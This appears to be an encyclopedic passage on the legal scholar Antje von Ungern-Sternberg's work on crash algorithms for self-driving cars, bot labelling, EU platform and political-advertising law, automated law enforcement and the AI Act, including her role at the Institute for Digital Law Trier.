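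Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 per cent risk of brain damage is worse than a 10 per cent risk of death, and how far two people's risks may differ before the law stops treating them as equal. She answers that crash algorithms need graded risks and "risk corridors", ranges within which different risks count as equivalent. She does not propose any figures.

### What she asks of parliament

In her 2017 chapter, von Ungern-Sternberg argues that human rights oblige states to outlaw crash settings that select victims by race, sex, age or similar characteristics. Beyond this minimum, she gives practical reasons for legislation. It is unclear whether programmers commit a crime if their algorithm kills someone. Manufacturers, insurers and owners all have an interest in selfish settings. An insurer might even prefer a car to hit cheaper vehicles, which would disadvantage poorer drivers. A legislature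 can weigh these interests publicly and give road users a rule they can rely on.

Besides random choice and the number of lives at stake, she offers parliament two criteria. One is to limit where the car may go in a dilemma. The law could forbid it to leave its lane, the road or the public traffic area, much as rails confine a train. This would protect pedestrians on the pavement and make accidents more predictable, but sometimes more people would die.

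The other criterion is fault. A car could hit a careless jaywalker rather than a pedestrian who has obeyed the rules. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers this lawful, partly because the 2006 ruling allows the state to hold attackers responsible for their actions. Jaywalking is much less serious than hijacking a plane, however, and she doubts that the criterion would work well. Often nobody can establish fault until after the accident, and children may not be responsible at all. If a bus driver falls asleep and drifts into the opposite lane, hitting the bus would also endanger its innocent passengers.

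### The Ethics Commission and the 2021 Act

The federal transport minister's Ethics Commission on automated driving reported in June 2017. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, the former constitutional judge for whom von Ungern-Sternberg had once worked. The commission agreed with her that human life comes before property and that age, sex and physical condition must not determine who is hit. It was more sceptical than she was of general rules and thought nobody could clearly standardise genuine dilemmas.

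The commission's members disagreed about how much the number of victims should matter, and their report reflects this. The commission accepted that programming cars to minimise victims could be compatible with human dignity if it lowers every road user's risk equally. It declined to conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save several, but left some room for this when several lives are already in immediate danger. It also insisted that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved third parties. In 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg called the findings on numbers "rather cryptic". In 2019 she acknowledged the disagreement but quoted only the permissive sentence, which makes the commission seem closer to her position than it was. Her reply on third parties is better. Someone has to define who is uninvolved, and the law could treat a pedestrian on the pavement as either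 a road user or a bystander.

The federal government introduced its bill for the Autonomous Driving Act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The Act took effect in July 2021 and requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority and, if harm to human life is unavoidable, does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

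A government decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), added that people outside the car must be protected no less than its passengers. Commentators call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company would put its passengers first. The rule is narrower than von Ungern-Sternberg's principle because it does not forbid a car to sacrifice its passengers too readily. The decree remains in force, with amendments from May 2026.

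German law has thus adopted her main prohibitions, but the 2021 Act and the original decree left open the choices she wanted parliament to consider: whether the number of people at risk counts, whether a car may swerve onto the pavement, and whether fault matters. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, criticises the Act for leaving these choices to manufacturers. Both think that a state may prescribe saving the larger group, but Kirchmair goes further, arguing that the duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights may well favour doing so, and that a state that chooses a lottery would therefore have to justify the additional deaths.

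The EU's technical rules of August 2022 for fully automated vehicles are similar to the German ones and also leave open whether the number of people at risk may count. They forbid weighing people by personal characteristics but require the car to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This fits von Ungern-Sternberg's distinction between valuing a life and predicting an injury. It is less clear how far this extends to age or sex, because the rules do not mention either in this context.

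### Are such cases too rare to matter?

A common objection is that cars will hardly ever have to choose between certain deaths, so legislators should not spend much time on such choices. Hölzer, of Hamburg University of Technology, observes that the literature concentrates on these crash scenarios. Kirchmair adds that philosophers devised "trolley" cases, in which a runaway tram will kill either five people or one, to explain moral intuitions, not to write traffic law. Cars are also far from being able to reliably predict who would survive a collision, let alone recognise someone's profession.

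Von Ungern-Sternberg concedes that engineers are mainly concerned with speed and lane position, and she doubts that a car will ever have to choose between one person and a hundred. But human mistakes and technical failures will continue to cause accidents, and engineers already design software to reduce the damage. Kirchmair adds that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary situations are likely to occur somewhere.

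The objection holds for deaths that are certain but is less convincing for risks. A car that moves away from an oncoming lorry may get closer to a cyclist, and its software then shifts risk from one person to another even if nobody is hurt. Von Ungern-Sternberg chose deadly cases because they show the legal problem most clearly. She considers it much more relevant in practice how far a car may favour its own passengers when lives are not at stake on both sides, but she gives no clear answer to that question.

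## The Institute for Digital Law Trier, online speech and automated enforcement

Much of von Ungern-Sternberg's work on digital law is connected to conferences she organised in Trier. In 2017, the year she took up her chair, she and Benjamin Raue, who works on intellectual property, began a series of public talks on law and digitalisation. The Institute for Digital Law Trier (IRDT) followed in 2019.

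### A small institute with three book series

The institute works on five subjects: human autonomy, political power, data and intellectual property, digital security, and AI. Examples from the IRDT's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022/23*, include the profiling of insurance customers and liability for data leaks. Experts in public and private law work together there and cooperate with the university's media researchers, computational linguists, economists and China specialists. The institute is small. According to the IRDT's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/25*, it had €100,000 for running costs in 2024, before a spending freeze cut that by almost 13 per cent. The state also paid for a manager, four half-time research posts and some office and library staff.

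Four professors ran the institute until recently: von Ungern-Sternberg, Raue, Thomas Rüfner and Lea Katharina Kumkar, who had replaced Peter Reiff in October 2024. Raue has since moved to the University of Bonn and become a senior fellow, according to the IRDT page on its friends' association. The IRDT's *Digitalisation and Law* page, with news up to July 2026, lists three directors, down from four in a version from the spring. The three are von Ungern-Sternberg, Rüfner and, most probably, Kumkar, whom the friends' page lists without a title.

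Raue succeeded von Ungern-Sternberg as managing director in April 2023 and held the post for two years. She was due to take over again in April 2025, and as managing director she now sits on the board of the friends' association.

She is also managing editor of two of the institute's three open-access series, which charge neither authors nor readers. One, *Staat und digitale Gesellschaft* ("The state and digital society"), mainly publishes dissertations and other monographs in public law. By March 2025 it had seven volumes, including one on how criminal police handle information and one on legal oversight of the intelligence services. The other, *Trier Studies on Digital Law*, began in March 2023 and mostly publishes conference papers.

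The institute's largest joint project in these years was DigitS EU, on Europe's "digital sovereignty". According to the IRDT's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023/24*, the project won approval in May 2023 under von Ungern-Sternberg's leadership, as part of a Rhineland-Palatinate state research programme. In its nine parts, lawyers study platforms, AI liability, disinformation and deepfakes, while other researchers examine how platform algorithms affect public opinion, how companies avoid EU rules, and what China does as a rival. Von Ungern-Sternberg and Raue are responsible for the part on platforms. The grant pays for staff at the institute until the end of 2026, and the group hoped to use it to win larger federal research grants.

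Four conferences match her later publications closely:

| Conference in Trier | Her publication |
|---|---|
| Democracy and AI, February 2018 | Volume edited with Sebastian Unger, 2019 |
| Algorithmic law enforcement, September 2021 | Handbook chapter, 2025 |
| Content regulation in the EU, October 2022 | Edited volume with her chapter on EU speech law, 2023 |
| AI and fundamental rights, September 2024 | Co-edited volume with her introduction, 2025 |

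### Bots and the fairness of debate

She and Unger held their conference on democracy and AI more than four years before ChatGPT was released. The AI that mattered for public debate then was software that ranked news, ran fake accounts or picked voters for advertising. Her chapter in the resulting volume is about how citizens form political opinions when such software is in use. Under German constitutional law, citizens should form their opinions freely, without direction from the state, so a government that regulates debate to protect it also interferes with it. The title of her 2020 article, "Between freedom and the need for regulation", refers to this difficulty.

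Her most specific proposal is a duty to label social bots, which are accounts run by software that appear to belong to people. In the title of a 2022 article listed by the University of Trier, she calls for more fairness in online communication and for this labelling duty as a way to protect democracy. The German states had already introduced such a duty in November 2020. Their Interstate Media Treaty requires people who post automatically from an account that looks like a person's to disclose the automation.

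Her word for fairness, *Lauterkeit*, is familiar from German competition law, which requires advertisers to make clear that they are advertising. The same reasoning applies to bots, because a thousand fake accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and readers can discount the accounts if they know they are fake. Labelling a message also restricts speech much less than deleting it, because the message stays online. Von Ungern-Sternberg had already treated freedom from manipulation as part of human autonomy in her 2018 article on artificial agents.

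The best objection is that enforcement can harm anonymous speech. Operators who want to deceive people will not label their bots, so someone has to find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of a network's million accounts are bots, and that its detection software catches 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the people. The software then flags 18,000 bots and 29,400 people, so about 62 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to humans. If the network asks all of them to prove who they are, a whistleblower or a teenager who has not come out to their family may stop posting. If it labels them all as bots, it discredits thousands of real speakers.

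This objection is weak against a duty on the people who run bots, since they know what they are doing and lose nothing they are entitled to, but it is strong against making networks verify identities to enforce that duty. Bot labels therefore probably work best against operators that would rather comply than risk a fine, such as parties and companies, and worst against foreign intelligence services. It is also unclear how a duty designed for bots applies to someone who has a language model write every post but publishes each one by hand.

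### Speech law moves to Brussels

In 2023 von Ungern-Sternberg published two chapters on how EU law increasingly governs online speech. The English one is titled "Freedom of Speech goes Europe", and the German one refers to the "Europeanisation" of freedom of expression. European countries used to set limits on speech mainly through national law, subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. Much now depends on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on platforms and other online intermediaries.

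The DSA mostly leaves other laws to define which content is illegal, and regulates how platforms deal with that content. Platforms must let users report illegal content, give reasons when they remove a post or make it harder to find, and let the affected user complain. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission supervises these larger platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

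This shift also changes which fundamental rights apply. In November 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court decided two cases about the "right to be forgotten", which von Ungern-Sternberg discussed in a podcast a year later. Where EU law leaves member states no discretion, the court now applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the Basic Law. The more completely the EU regulates platforms, the less German users can rely on the free speech case law that the court has developed since the 1950s. Her habilitation thesis had asked what gives law democratic legitimacy when it comes from outside the national parliament, and the same question arises with online speech, a field on which democracy depends.

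Critics of the DSA object that it gives too much influence over speech to the Commission, an executive body with its own political interests. "Systemic risk" is a vague term, and a post can add to such a risk without being illegal. A platform that fears a large fine may therefore suppress lawful posts. The EU also based the regulation on its power over the internal market, because it has no general power to regulate public debate.

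In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the platform X, for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these concerned anyone's opinions, so the fine does not support the fear of censorship. That objection will be harder to answer if the Commission ever fines a platform for doing too little to reduce a risk to public debate.

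Researchers need access because nobody can judge a systemic risk without data on what platforms show their users. The IRDT reports that DigitS EU and another research project, TWON, sent the Commission an opinion on these access rules. Systemic risks were also the institute's theme for 2025. Von Ungern-Sternberg spoke on them in Paris that June, the institute held its annual conference on them in September, and in June 2026 it announced the publication *Systemic Risks in the Digital Age*.

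### Political targeting

Political targeting means using data about people to choose who sees a political advertisement. It became notorious in March 2018, a few weeks after the Trier conference on democracy and AI, when newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users for election campaigns. In February 2025, shortly before the German federal election, the news site netzpolitik.org interviewed von Ungern-Sternberg for an analysis headlined "Illegal election advertising with taxpayers' money". Later that year, she and Pia Diemath, a researcher at the institute, published an article on political targeting in the EU.

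The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It allows advertisers to target people online only with data collected directly from those people, and only with their separate and explicit consent to its use for political advertising. It bans all profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions. Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor.

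The case for these rules is about democracy as well as privacy. A party can promise lower rents to tenants and higher property values to homeowners, and if each group sees only its own advertisement, neither notices the contradiction. Opponents and journalists who don't see the advertisements cannot respond to them.

However, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the rules, which Meta called unworkable. A large party with many followers can still reach voters for free, but a new party or a local campaign has lost a cheap way of becoming known. Platforms also still personalise unpaid posts, which the regulation largely does not cover. These problems count more against the regulation's broad definition of political advertising and its paperwork than against limits on profiling, because the companies could have kept selling untargeted advertisements.

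### Should people be able to break the law?

Von Ungern-Sternberg wrote about self-driving cars for the first edition of a research handbook on AI law, and about automated law enforcement for the second. *Automated law enforcement* (2025) describes its subject as the dream of a world in which digital technology prevents breaches of the law. Her examples are filters that stop illegal content from going online and a car that works only if the driver is fit and sober. With a speed camera, by contrast, drivers can still speed and are fined afterwards. She accepts that compliance with the law is important, but concentrates on the possible harm of enforcing it automatically and on the European rules that apply.

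One kind of harm arises when filters block lawful uploads by mistake. A filter can recognise a film clip but cannot reliably tell whether the uploader was making a parody, which copyright law allows. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted copyright filters only if they distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. German law tries to achieve this by presuming that certain uploads are lawful. If a user combines a short extract, such as up to 15 seconds of film, with other material, the upload normally stays online until the platform has dealt with any complaint.

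Automated enforcement can also require surveillance of everyone. To stop the few drivers who are drunk, cars have to test every driver. The Constitutional Court held in December 2018 that automatic number-plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they scan, even if the police find no match and delete the data immediately.

Private companies can use the same technology to enforce their own claims. A French bank leased out batteries for electric cars on terms that let it block recharging remotely once it had terminated the lease. In October 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held this term invalid for consumers. The bank would otherwise have had to go to court to get its battery back, but the term meant that the customer had to go to court to be able to drive. The judges cited a dissertation by Hanno Magnus on remote control of connected devices,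 which the IRDT had published in one of its series.

Von Ungern-Sternberg raised a more fundamental question at the institute's 2021 conference, in a talk entitled "A constitutional right to break the law?" Other scholars have argued for such a right to limit technology that makes offences impossible. One reason to take it seriously is that someone who has been drinking may have to drive an injured person to hospital. Another is that laws can be unjust, and people have sometimes got them repealed by openly breaking them. Obedience also loses some of its moral value if nobody could have acted differently.

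The law already excuses or justifies some conduct in an emergency, so the hospital case requires technology that leaves room for exceptions, not a right to break the law. Von Ungern-Sternberg takes a similar approach in her work on cars, where she would allow a car to cross a solid line to get past an obstacle if someone can legally justify the exception. Civil disobedience is different because an unjust law contains no exception for people who reject it. She asked whether there is a constitutional right to break the law, but the summary of her 2025 chapter does not assert one.

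Her critics can point to the value of consistent enforcement. Human discretion helps well-connected people and often harms minorities, as shown by her own example of police stopping people of colour more often. A machine that tests every driver treats them all alike. Critics can also argue that a drunk driver's moral freedom is of no benefit to the person the driver kills.

This objection is convincing for the alcohol lock. The rule is clear, the harm cannot be undone, and sober drivers lose little more than a few seconds and some privacy. It is much less convincing for speech, where the same words can be a crime or a quotation depending on the context, and where a consistently wrong filter silences the same people every time. EU vehicle law takes a cautious middle course. Since July 2024, all new cars have had to include a speed assistant, but the driver can override it or switch it off.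 Manufacturers must also make it possible to fit an alcohol lock, though the EU does not require the lock itself.

### The AI Act and fundamental rights

In July 2021, less than three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, von Ungern-Sternberg and Raue held an online conference to assess the proposal. The institute held another event on the Act in September 2024, eight weeks after it entered into force. Speakers from France, Norway, Taiwan, the United States and the Commission discussed whether the Act strikes a fair balance between promoting innovation and protecting fundamental rights. Von Ungern-Sternberg edited the resulting volume, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), with Raue, Kumkar and Rüfner, and wrote its introduction.

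The title pairs fundamental rights with the AI Act, but the two work differently. Fundamental rights usually protect a particular person against a particular measure, and a court weighs the facts of the case. The AI Act is largely product safety law, which requires a type of product to be checked before anyone uses it. It also has some elements that are closer to fundamental rights. For example, public authorities and certain companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, and people can demand an explanation of some decisions.

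Von Ungern-Sternberg argued in earlier work that discrimination and data protection law already prohibit unjustified profiling. If so, the AI Act's duties may add costs without prohibiting much that was lawful before. The best reply to this objection is that the older laws mostly take effect after the harm, whereas the AI Act makes developers test and document their systems in advance, which gives authorities records to examine.

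The volume's subtitle refers to the Act's implications for global technology regulation. The American legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several. AI may fit this pattern less well than chemicals or cars, because a company can easily switch off a digital service in one region. In 2024 Apple and Meta both held AI products back from the EU, citing European regulation.

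### Data protection, international law and the 2026 volume

Since May 2023 von Ungern-Sternberg has also co-edited the *Beck'scher Online-Kommentar Datenschutzrecht*, a standard German commentary on data protection law, with Heinrich Amadeus Wolff and Stefan Brink, a former data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg. Such commentaries explain a statute article by article, and German judges and lawyers routinely consult them, so this work may well reach more practitioners than her essays do. She comments on Article 11 of the GDPR, which spares organisations from having to identify people merely to comply with the regulation, and Article 23, which allows states to restrict data protection rights for purposes such as security and the prosecution of crime. She and Brink also write the commentary's introduction to the EU's newer laws on sharing data.

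Her work on international law includes a 26-page entry on AI for a reference work. The notice *KI + Völkerrecht* on the IRDT website dates the book to 2025, while the Universität Trier's *Publikationen* database dates it to 2026. She had previously organised a workshop in 2021 and a conference in 2022 on democracy and information warfare, both with Thomas Burri of the University of St. Gallen. Information warfare raises the problem of bots in a setting where national law is least effective. International law forbids states to coerce one another in their internal affairs, but lawyers disagree about whether a covert campaign of false posts amounts to coercion.

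*Verfassungsrechtspflege*, the volume for the Constitutional Court's 75th anniversary, appeared in 2026. In the foreword, Brosius-Gersdorf, Gärditz, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues write that the court still enjoys high public esteem but faces attacks of a new kind and severity. They add that parliament has written basic rules about the court into the Basic Law because it no longer trusted all political forces to keep the court working. Von Ungern-Sternberg's chapter is on digital change in the state and society. The university's database also lists an undated chapter by her on online speech and platform regulation for the *Cambridge Handbook of Freedom of Expression*.
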